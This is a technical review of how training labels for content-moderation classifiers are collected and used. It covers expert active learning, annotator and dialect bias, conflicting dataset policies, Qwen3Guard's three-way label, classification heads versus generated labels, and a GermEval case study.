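One way around the arithmetic is to choose which items to label. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google does this for unsafe advertising. Their example is clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads. The method has five steps:

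1. A language model without any fine-tuning for the task reads a definition of clickbait and labels a large pool of ads.
2. Software groups similar ads into clusters, separately for the ads labelled clickbait and the ads labelled benign. If a clickbait cluster overlaps with a benign one, the model is probably confused about that kind of ad.
3. In each overlap, the software finds pairs of ads that lie closest together but have opposite labels. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, those that cover more of the pool take priority.
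4. Human experts label both ads in each pair.
5. The team splits the expert labels at random, using one part to test the current model and the other to fine-tune it. The new model then starts the next round.

The cycle ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when it stops improving.

The opposite labels in step 3 are only the model's guesses. If the experts give both ads the same label, they have corrected one of the model's mistakes. If they give the ads different labels, the team gains a contrastive pair (two nearly identical examples with opposite labels), which shows the model where the boundary between the labels is.

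However, the loop can miss a whole kind of violation. If the model always labels it benign, and those ads resemble nothing the model flags, they never end up in an overlap and no expert sees them. OpenAI's 2022 selection method included some random samples in each batch, which gives such cases at least a small chance of being found. Krause and Chang don't mention using random samples.

They tested the method on two versions of Google's small Gemini Nano model, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, and on two tasks, described only as less and more complex. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task, around 5% of which marked violations. The loop produced about 400 expert-labelled training examples for the less complex task in six rounds, and 250 for the more complex one in five. About 40% of these examples were violations.

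Even policy experts disagree about many ads, so Krause and Chang had no answers they could treat as correct. They therefore used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement.

| Cohen's kappa | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8B model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
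| 3.25B model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25B model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65% with a tiny fraction of the data. The smaller one only matched its earlier kappa of 0.13, which is so close to chance that doing so with less data isn't much of an achievement. Even the best models agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowd workers did, so the method produced a cheap substitute for crowd workers that was still well short of expert quality.

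The title's factor of 10,000 refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no results. In their experiments, the reduction was between 220-fold and 400-fold. The experts also labelled test examples, about 250 for the easier task and 150 for the harder one. If two experts judged every ad, they made roughly 1,300 judgements in total for the easier task and 800 for the harder one. That is still so little work that a team can retrain quickly when a policy changes or a new kind of bad ad appears.

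#### The quality threshold

Krause and Chang say labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably. This is a rule of thumb from their own use cases, and they publish no curve showing where the benefit disappears. On the harder task, the experts reached only 0.78 and the larger model still improved, so the method doesn't fail abruptly below 0.8.

The agreement needed to meet the threshold depends on the share of items that are violations. If 40% are violations, a kappa of 0.8 means that two labellers agree on about 90% of items. The labellers in the 2% example, who were right 95% of the time, would have a kappa of only 0.41 against the true labels. To reach 0.8 in that example, they would have to mislabel fewer than 1% of posts.

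#### What caused the improvement

Google changed three things. Experts replaced crowd workers, the loop replaced whatever sampling method had produced the crowd data, and the share of violations rose from about 5% to 40%. If labellers mislabelled 5% of the ads in each set, the change in balance alone would cut the share of violation labels that were wrong from half to 7%. The real figure would be higher for the selected ads, because the loop picks difficult ones. Fine-tuning on 400 random ads labelled by experts, or on crowd labels for the ads that the loop selected, would help to separate these effects, but Krause and Chang report neither experiment.

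The test also favours the new method. The test ads came from the same loop as the expert training data, so they were in-distribution for the models trained on expert labels and quite unlike most of the crowdsourced ads. The crowd-trained models may do better on ordinary traffic, where most ads are harmless and easy to recognise. With only 150 test ads on the harder task, a kappa of 0.38 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, which is as large as the gain, so the result there is less certain than on the easier task.

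Expert labels on confusing cases are probably worth more than crowd labels on random ones, but the study doesn't show whether a platform should spend its money on better labellers or on better selection of cases.

### What agreement between teachers can remove

Expert review doesn't scale to a training set of several hundred thousand items, so some companies use other models to check them. *Xuanwu* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model from Hello Group, a Chinese social networking company. The model moderates images and text, including contact details that spammers hide in pictures with watermarks or distorted lettering. The team cut a corpus of 840,000 items to about 70,000.

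They cross-checked the items with stronger models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-14B, and also rescored the items by loss. A high loss can mean that the label is wrong or that the item is hard. The team compared the losses and confidence of a 2-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model to sort items into easy, medium and hard. Comparing two sizes plausibly helps distinguish wrong labels from hard items, since an item with a high loss only on the smaller model is more likely to be hard than mislabeled.

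Without this curation, recall on the team's set of disguised images fell from 82.8% to 79.4%, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.08% to 0.31%. Recall here is the share of forbidden characters that the model reads correctly, so it measures how well the model reads text more than how well it judges content. If the false-positive rate is a share of all 2,504 test images, false positives rose from two to about eight. The comparison removed an image-filtering step as well as the teachers' cross-checks, so the effect of the cross-checks alone is unknown.

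The team also did not show that 70,000 examples are enough. The final SFT stage used 8.4 million examples, including 8 million of general material to preserve the model's other abilities and 359,000 on moderation. An earlier training stage included another 646,000 moderation examples.

Cross-checking helps more when the teachers make different mistakes. Suppose two teachers each mislabel 10% of items in a yes/no task, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of the items, and both are wrong on 1%. Keeping only the items they agree on cuts the error rate from 10% to 1.2%.

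If half of each teacher's errors are shared, for example because both get the same policy exception wrong, they agree on 91% of the items. That looks better than 82%, but 5.8% of the kept labels are wrong. The filter has removed nearly all the unrelated errors and none of the shared ones. Adding a third teacher that makes the same shared errors wouldn't remove them either.

General models learn from much the same public text, so they are likely to share errors where a company's rules differ from common opinion. These errors are clustered, which makes them more damaging than random noise. A filter that discards every disagreement also loses hard items with correct labels, as Tencent's rejection rule did. Meta instead uses disagreement to select items for training.

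Khan and Misri had a language model write every message to fit an intended answer. A second pass then answered without seeing the intended answer, and they kept only the messages where the two matched. They point out that this check can't remove an error that both passes share. When they asked a model from another family to label the test items, it disagreed with 3.5% of the surviving labels. On questions with a choice of named options, 16 of its 33 disagreements named the option that Laya was most likely to confuse with the original answer.

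Some of those disagreements may be the third model's own mistakes, and the researchers estimate that errors at this rate would lower Laya's score by at most 1.3 points. Still, the pattern suggests that the label errors left after a cross-check are often the harmful kind. A person can find them by reading a sample of the items on which the teachers agree, which teams have the least reason to look at.

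### How far a few thousand labels go

Laya's accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off. It scored 69.4% before fine-tuning, 74.3% with 143 examples, 79.8% with 564, 84.8% with 1,413 and 87.0% with 2,108. The last 710 examples did not measurably improve accuracy. All the test messages came from the same generator as the training data, so accuracy may take more examples to level off on real messages, which vary more.

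Training longer on the same examples was a poor substitute for adding new ones. When Khan and Misri trained on the 143 examples for 54 passes instead of four, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 6.7 to 20.6 percentage points.

A simple statistical classifier that counts words and letter sequences was 21 points behind Laya with 143 training examples, but only one point behind with all 2,818. Pretraining helped most when labels were scarce, so a team with many thousands of labels for a simple task may not need a language model.

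For moderation, a useful measure of what a few thousand human labels can do comes from Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*. They collected 8,000 tweets and had at least three people label each one for six kinds of sensitive content, which were attacks on others, profanity, sexual material, drugs, self-harm and spam. About 6,000 tweets went into training. The scores are F1, averaged over the classes:

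| | Sensitive or not | By category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 85.6 | 69.8 |
| Small model pretrained on tweets, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o, examples in the prompt | 83.3 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 75.7 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 72.0 | – |
| Google's Perspective | 70.0 | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 55.0 | – |

Fine-tuning raised Llama 3's score by more than 10 points, and the fine-tuned model beat the ready-made moderation tools by a wide margin. Part of that margin arises because the tools follow their own taxonomies, which don't match the dataset's labels. For example, Llama Guard 2 has no category for profanity, the most common label in this dataset.

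According to the researchers' summary, OpenAI's models trail the fine-tuned ones by 10% to 15%. That is roughly right for GPT-4o without examples on the simpler task, but adding a few examples to the prompt reduced the gap to about two points on both tasks. GPT-4o is also an old model. The tweet model may be the stronger argument for fine-tuning in this table, because it came within about two points of the best score with only 355 million parameters.

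The scores behind these averages differ widely between categories. Drugs, self-harm and spam each make up 3% to 4% of the tweets, or about 180 to 230 training examples, and the fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 53.9, 50.6 and 61.2 on them. It scored 90.6 on profanity, which had around 1,800 examples. The team used keywords to find the tweets, so about half are sensitive, whereas an estimate they cite puts inappropriate content at 5% to 7% of what users see. Six thousand random tweets would have contained far fewer examples of the rare categories.

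The number of examples doesn't fully explain the differences in F1, though. Attacks on others had about 1,000 training examples and an F1 of 61.7, while sexual material had fewer than 600 and an F1 of 85.8. The labellers agreed so poorly on how to tell hate speech from other attacks that the researchers merged the two. Agreement across all categories was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two labellers.

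Antypas and colleagues marked a tweet as sensitive if at least one person answered "yes" and nobody answered "no". They chose this rule over a majority vote partly to catch more sensitive content. But a tweet with two "yes" votes and one "no" counts as harmless under their rule and as sensitive under a majority vote. When people disagree this much about the labels, the rule for combining their answers determines part of what the model learns, and collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't change that.

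## Annotator bias and disagreement in the training labels

More labels average out random errors but not systematic ones, which *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines as consistent and predictable. Annotators who tend to misjudge posts in a certain dialect make systematic errors. A model trained on their labels can't distinguish these errors from the policy, so it learns both.

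Systematic labelling errors also distort test scores when the same annotators label the test set. Suppose they label 60% of the harmless posts in some dialect as offensive. On these posts, a classifier that wrongly flags them all would score 60%, while one that correctly passes them all would score 40%.

Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, challenged the belief that a kappa of 0.8 guarantees good data. They showed that a model can learn from labels with low agreement as long as the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement has a pattern, the model learns the pattern, and its measured performance looks better than it is. Annotators who share a bias can reach a high kappa.

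### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

A classifier can become biased even if every label is correct. Early versions of a toxic comment classifier at Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*).

The training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the share was similar in the training data, nearly 60% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a model could lower its loss by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of this kind of bias: the people who post,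 the people who label, and the way a team selects items for labelling.

Dixon and colleagues measured the bias by inserting identity terms into sentence templates to create 77,000 test sentences. Half were toxic ("I hate all ...") and half were harmless ("I am a ... person, ask me anything"). They compared the false-positive rate for each term with the overall rate and added up the differences.

To reduce this bias, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. They chose the passages so that, among texts of similar length, those containing a given term were toxic about as often as the dataset average. They matched by length because toxic comments tend to be short. The summed differences used to measure bias fell by only 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9, while adding the same number of random passages raised them slightly, to 77.7. Performance on ordinary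 comments hardly changed. The method needed less than 4% more data and no new labels.

Developers still use similar methods. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) trained its Qwen3Guard moderation models on pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". This stops the model from treating "make" as a sign of danger. But "bomb" still perfectly predicts the label in this pair, so the data would also need harmless questions about bombs.

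### African American English on Twitter

In the Wikipedia data, the main problem was which comments contained the identity terms. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found evidence that the labels themselves can be biased. They examined two widely used sets of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. An existing statistical model used the words in each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. That probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller set (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

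Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The classifier trained on the smaller set labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for wording typical of white users. For the classifier trained on the larger set, the rates of false "abusive" labels were 26.0% and 4.5%. The classifier trained on the smaller set was nonetheless more accurate overall on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Annotators had labelled most of the African American English tweets as offensive, so errors on the non-offensive ones had little effect on overall accuracy.

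These figures don't prove that the labels were wrong. The team that built the smaller dataset found tweets by searching for terms from a hate-speech database, so the tweets were not typical of either dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on other collections of tweets as well. The classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American than if its author was white. The researchers had to assume that tweets from both groups are equally toxic on average to call this bias.

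Their experiment with annotators tested the labels more directly. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five judgements of each from three separate groups of workers. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the likely dialect, and a third received instructions to consider the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

| | Tweet only | With likely dialect | With likely race |
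|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the share of tweets that workers thought could offend someone. The reduction in the share that offended the workers themselves was statistically significant only in the race group. So the label depends partly on what annotators know about the author.

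The experiment doesn't show which labels are right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and those asked to think about race may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues didn't test whether training a classifier on the new labels would reduce its bias.

According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a 2019 study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. The review also describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English.

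### The same biases in newer classifiers

Dixon, Sap and their colleagues trained small neural networks, not fine-tuned language models, but fine-tuned models can also be biased. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used fine-tuned model, scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. Pretraining might reduce such bias, because it exposes a model to far more ordinary uses of identity terms and dialects.

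Commercial services have similar problems. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five of them, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The services often relied on terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They over-flagged content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people and replies that challenged hate speech, and they missed hate speech that was only implied.

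*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) isolated the effect of dialect by using GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators in five varieties of English. One fine-tuned filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. Typing errors changed the prompts' numerical representations as much as the dialects did but had almost no effect on the false-positive rate, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the results.

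OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, wrongly flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught only 26.9% of the toxic prompts in African American English and 30.0% of those in standard English.

Kim and colleagues trained similar filters themselves and found that a small amount of dialect data nearly eliminated the gap in false-positive rates between dialects and standard English. The gap averaged 11.5 percentage points when they trained on standard English alone, 5.2 points when 0.5% of the training prompts were in dialect, and 0.1 points at 1%, or about 40 prompts.

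However, their task was easy, with accuracy close to 100%, and the dialect prompts kept the labels of the standard English originals, so no annotator could misjudge the dialect. If annotators had labelled the dialect prompts and shared the bias that Sap and colleagues found, adding more of these prompts could have reinforced that bias.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or affection, are a harder case. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested guard models and general-purpose language models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and about 59% of the uses were reclaimed. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, put reclaimed and derogatory uses in largely the same harm categories.

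Cohen's kappa between the systems and the community's majority labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system did worse than chance.

The test put the guard models at a disadvantage because the annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 received only the text. WildGuard's developers also designed it to judge conversations with a chatbot, not posts. Still, a system that flags every reclaimed use would be a poor choice for a platform where such language is common.

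Chance and Chang had expected general-purpose models to do better than models fine-tuned for moderation, because they thought such fine-tuning destroys nuance, but they found no consistent difference. The bias therefore can't come only from moderation labels. Changing the written policy to allow reclaimed language helped one guard model, ShieldGemma, whose F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which increases the risk of missing real abuse.

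### Conflicting labels across datasets

Even careful annotators produce conflicting labels if they follow different policies, so which of two models scores better can depend on the policy used to label the test set. In Qwen's tests of existing guard models, WildGuard had an F1 of 89.4 and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma 70.3 on prompts from Aegis, an NVIDIA safety dataset with a strict policy. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has a more permissive policy, WildGuard scored 72.1 and ShieldGemma 82.1.

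Combining such datasets for training creates a policy that nobody wrote, because the relative sizes of the datasets determine how the model treats content they label differently. Suppose a strict dataset labels 6,000 posts of one kind unsafe, and a permissive dataset labels 4,000 similar posts safe. If the model can't tell the sources apart, it minimises its loss by giving all these posts a score of 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 flags every one. If the numbers were reversed, the score would be 0.4 and every post would pass.

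If the model can distinguish the sources, for instance because one contains tweets and the other chatbot prompts, it can instead learn the shortcut of applying the strict policy to anything that reads like a tweet.

One remedy is to relabel all the data under a single policy. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes doing this for samples from nine safety datasets. Three models from different companies labelled each item using a shared taxonomy of 15 categories, and human annotators with strict definitions settled the disputed cases. Another remedy is to keep the original labels and state each dataset's strictness in the instruction, as *Shieldstral* does.

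### Qwen3Guard's third label

Qwen3Guard classifies content as safe, unsafe or controversial. The controversial label is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or that applications may classify differently. A platform can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode) without retraining the model.

The training set contained 1.19 million items, but few examples that were clearly controversial. Qwen found more by exploiting the fact that the balance of labels in training affects a model's strictness:

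1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on half A, one with a larger share of unsafe examples and the other with a larger share of safe ones.
3. Have both models label half B, and mark the items on which they disagree as controversial.
4. Repeat with the halves reversed, so that no model labels the data it was trained on.

Qwen's report is inconsistent about step 2. It first says that more safe examples make a model more permissive, but then describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples. The first statement fits how training works, so the second is probably a mistake.

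Doubling the number of safe examples halves an ideal model's odds that an item is unsafe, and doubling the number of unsafe examples doubles those odds. An item with a 60% chance of being unsafe has odds of 1.5, which become 0.75 in the permissive model and 3 in the strict one. The permissive model therefore puts the chance at 43% and labels the item safe, while the strict model puts it at 75% and labels it unsafe. With these ratios, the two models disagree about any item that a model trained on the original data would give between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of being unsafe. Qwen chose its actual ratios by testing on validation data.

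The method therefore finds items near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Some are there because policies differ, but others may be hard to understand or have noisy labels. The method also can't find a bias that runs through the whole training set. If nearly all the labels mark a harmless dialect as offensive, both models will classify it as unsafe.

Qwen then used a larger model to correct remaining label errors, which raised average scores by about half a point to one point. The following F1 scores are for the 4-billion-parameter model before that step. The averages are calculated from Qwen's results on seven prompt benchmarks and seven response benchmarks.

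| | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation set prompts | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis prompts | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Average, prompts | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Average, responses | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 |

The third label raises scores substantially on individual benchmarks, but only in the mode that suits each one. On average, neither mode beats the two-label model for prompts, and strict mode beats it by about one point for responses. Choosing the better mode for each benchmark raises the averages to 89.4 for prompts and 83.4 for responses. Qwen's headline averages for the finished models are calculated this way, which gives the models an advantage over competitors tested in a single mode.

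A platform could make the same choice if it had enough labelled examples to see which mode matched its policy. It could also use those examples to adjust the score threshold of a two-label model, which would take fewer resources. Qwen's comparison doesn't include this option.

The modes matter less for responses than for prompts. Qwen suggests that some datasets allow borderline prompts because the chatbot may still answer safely, while others block them before it can answer.

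### Whether to resolve disagreement or keep it

Google's selection loop and the relabelling of the nine safety datasets both treat disagreement as a problem that experts or a clearer policy should resolve. There is a good practical case for this, since a platform has to decide what to do with each post and users can reasonably expect it to treat similar posts alike.

Other researchers argue that disagreement contains information. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites several studies that take this view. It also cites earlier work in which people often disagreed about German hate speech, even with detailed guidelines. A majority vote hides much of this variation. Suppose 80% of people would call a certain kind of post harmless and 20% would call it hateful. If five people chosen at random vote on each post, 94% of the final labels will be "harmless".

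One way to preserve disagreement between annotators is to train on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. If a share q of them called a post hateful and the model gives it a score s, the loss is −[q log s + (1 − q) log(1 − s)], which is lowest when s equals q. Another is to give the model a separate output for each annotator.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset that separates hateful, offensive and normal posts. Annotators disagreed about 67.9% of the offensive posts but only 35.5% of the normal ones. Models were more than 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on agreed ones. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since another group of annotators might have chosen a different label for the same post. Neither soft labels nor separate outputs restored accuracy at the boundary between hateful and offensive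 posts, but separate outputs did make the models less confident in their mistakes there, which could help a platform decide which posts to send to human reviewers.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates three causes of disagreement: mistakes in doing the task, unclear policies and differences in values. In one dataset of chatbot replies to hostile prompts, an annotator who marked a polite refusal as unsafe had probably judged the prompt instead of the reply, and better instructions could fix that. If the policy is unclear, its writers should clarify it. Neither change helps when annotators understand the policy and still disagree about what is harmful. Experts may agree with one another more often, but perhaps only because they share the same values.

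Replacing human annotators with language models doesn't remove the choice either. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models on four tasks and found no clear tendency to side with annotators of a particular gender, race or level of education. This is reassuring about whose views the models' labels reflect, but the study didn't test whether the models misjudge a dialect. A single label from a model, like a majority vote, also doesn't record disagreement.

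Chance and Chang took their reclaimed-slur posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how attitudes to such language vary within communities. The dataset includes every annotator's answers but no final label, so they had to take a majority vote to calculate kappa.

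## Label words, classification heads and confidence scores

Once a team has its labels, it has to choose how the model will return them. ShieldGemma and Shieldstral answer with a word, while OpenAI's 2022 classifier used heads that output only scores. The two designs reach similar accuracy but differ in what a team can change later.

### What each design keeps

Before a language model predicts a word, it condenses the text into a hidden state, a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers. Its output layer holds a list of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. To get a token's score, or logit, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A model that classifies by writing a label keeps this layer, in which "yes", "no" and "hate" already have meanings from pretraining, so it can make a reasonable guess before any fine-tuning.

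A classification head is a new output layer with one output per category. A simple head for four categories needs about 16,000 weights, while an output layer for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 400 million. The head's weights start out random, so it learns the categories entirely from the labelled examples. The layers below it keep their pretrained knowledge of language. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) describes a typical head with three layers, the last with two outputs.

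Suppose a platform bans gambling adverts. If its model writes labels, the developers can add the new category's name and definition to the prompt and test it the same day. This might not work well, because the model may be biased towards the labels used in training. If the model has a classification head instead, the developers have to add an output with untrained weights, collect examples of gambling adverts and train again.

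A classification head has the advantage of always returning a valid label in one forward pass, while a model that writes out its labels must generate several tokens for one such as "call2violence".

Comparisons of heads and label-writing show small differences in accuracy. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), heads beat label-writing on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, by 2.5 points with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.5 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With 4 billion parameters, the gap was 0.3 points and no longer statistically significant. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) found that heads matched or beat label-writing on single-label patents and needed far fewer trained weights. Label-writing was competitive when a patent could have several labels. *GenCLS++* (2025) cites earlier reports that label-writing did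 worse on some benchmarks, but achieved higher accuracy with its own label-writing method, which adds reinforcement learning.

### Three methods on the same German tweets

GermEval 2026 was a competition to detect harmful content in German tweets from a right-wing extremist network. Its four tasks were to find calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violent statements and criminal defamation. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the entry that won all four tasks and compares prompting, label-writing and classification heads on the same data.

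The harmful classes are very rare. For the democratic order, the training data contains 13,818 tweets labelled "nothing", 1,839 with legitimate criticism, 143 with illegal agitation and 53 that call for overthrowing the government. The competition used macro-F1, the unweighted average of each class's F1 score, so the class with 53 tweets counts as much as the class with 13,818. A program that labels every tweet "nothing" would be right 87% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 23.

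The team used five models, four with 7 to 14 billion parameters and one with 128 billion. For the prompting baseline, the largest model wrote candidate prompts, the team tested them on each model with 10 to 20 tweets per class, and the next round started from the best ones. For label-writing, the team used LoRA to fine-tune the models to output the category's name, given a prompt that defined all the categories. The classification heads had two layers and took the last token's hidden state as input.

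The team trained each model five times, each time testing it on a different fifth of the data. These scores are averages of the best three runs, which makes them all slightly flattering:

| Macro-F1 | Call to action | Democratic order | Violence | Defamation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, average of five models | 60.3 | 26.8 | 23.6 | 56.0 |
| Prompt, 128B model | 79.4 | 35.1 | 36.0 | 71.1 |
| Label-writing, average | 86.1 | 67.5 | 54.4 | 81.8 |
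| Head, average | 86.1 | 67.1 | 53.8 | 81.6 |

Fine-tuning beat prompting by a wide margin. On the democratic order, three of the five prompted models scored below a program that always answers "nothing". But the team didn't test a frontier model as a classifier, and prompting one might have worked much better.

The two kinds of fine-tuning scored about the same on average, but the heads were less reliable on the 128B model. In one of its five runs on the democratic order, the head scored 24.1, about the same as always answering "nothing". Averaging only the best three runs hides this failure. Over all five runs, the 128B model scored 56.2 with a head and 68.2 with label-writing.

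### Focal loss and class weights

With ordinary training, thousands of harmless tweets dominate the loss, so a model can reduce it substantially without learning the rare classes. Steigerwald and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write 2,634 synthetic tweets for the rare classes. They also changed the loss for the classification heads, but not for the models that write the label as text.

Class weights multiply the loss on each example by a number that is larger for rarer classes. With 144 synthetic tweets added, the smallest class had 197 examples. If the weights are inversely proportional to class size, a mistake on one of these counts 70 times as much as the same mistake on a "nothing" tweet. The multiplier also applies to wrong labels, so a harmless tweet mislabelled as a call to overthrow the government gets as much weight as 70 correctly labelled harmless ones.

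Focal loss depends on how well the model already does on each example. If p is the probability it gives to the correct class, then

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy loss. The team set γ to 2, which cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.001 for a tweet with p = 0.9, but only from 1.20 to 0.59 for one with p = 0.3. The difficult tweet's loss is then about 560 times the easy one's, up from 11 times.

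The label-writing models did as well with ordinary cross-entropy as the classification heads did with these remedies, though the heads might have done worse without them.

Class weighting and focal loss also distort the model's probabilities. A weight of 70 on the rare class multiplies its odds by 70, which turns a true chance of 2% into a score of 0.59. Focal loss pulls scores towards 0.5. If 90% of some group of posts are violations, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives them a score of 0.9, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.69.

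### Why the two kinds of model vote together

If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the classifiers share, and the same is true when teacher models check one another's labels.

Heads and label-writing models are likely to make different mistakes. A label-writing model starts from the pretrained meanings of its label words, so it may misclassify a tweet whose category has a misleading name. A head starts without those meanings and may misclassify a tweet unlike any in its training data. In the Nürnberg entry, the weighted loss also pushed the heads towards predicting the rare classes.

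The final system used nine voting models per task, in three groups of three. The winning combination for violence used only models with classification heads, while those for the other three tasks included both kinds of model. On the hidden test data, the combinations scored 89.6 for calls to action, 71.6 for the democratic order, 54.8 for violence and 83.0 for defamation.

Steigerwald and colleagues credit the result to voters that make independent errors, but the voters also differed in base model and training classes, so the entry doesn't isolate the effect of mixing classification heads with label-writing. On calls to action, a submission of six voters that all used heads scored 89.2, only 0.4 points below the winning mixture. The winning voters disagreed most on the democratic order, mainly because one group had trained without the "nothing" class and so could never predict it.

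In the team's own cross-validation, the winning combinations beat the best single model by roughly 0.4 to 3.5 points. The team trained 469 models to choose from, which took about 4,000 GPU-hours. Running nine voting models in sequence takes 6 to 13 seconds per tweet, so the system as it stands is too slow for a platform that needs an answer in a fraction of a second.

### Small encoders and unfamiliar labels

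Encoder models take less compute than models that generate text. They read the whole text at once and turn it into vectors, but they cannot write anything. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained three of them, with 145 to 209 million parameters, in *GLiNER Guard*. These models take the category names as text and score how well each one fits the content, so in principle a developer can add a category by typing its name.

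On five safety tests, the two compact versions averaged F1 scores of 73.8 and 74.3, and the larger Omni version averaged 76.9. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 75.3. The compact versions took about 0.02 seconds per request, while the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard took 0.74 seconds.

The researchers then tested the models on labels unrelated to safety. Banking77 sorts bank customers' messages into 77 intentions, and SST-2 sorts film reviews into positive and negative.

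| Accuracy | Banking77 | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compact, text and labels read separately | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Compact, text and labels read together | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Omni | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| GLiNER2, the model Omni started from | 0.70 | 0.86 |

One of the compact versions scored 0.01 and 0.50, the same as guessing would. It accepts any label a developer types but may not be able to use that label.

The compact versions started from a pretrained encoder that had not learned to match texts with arbitrary labels, so the comparison with Omni doesn't show that safety training destroyed this ability. GLiNER2 had learned it, and the loss from fine-tuning is the drop of 11 or 12 points from GLiNER2 to Omni. A new category of harm would be closer to the training data than a banking question, so the compact versions might handle it better than these scores suggest.

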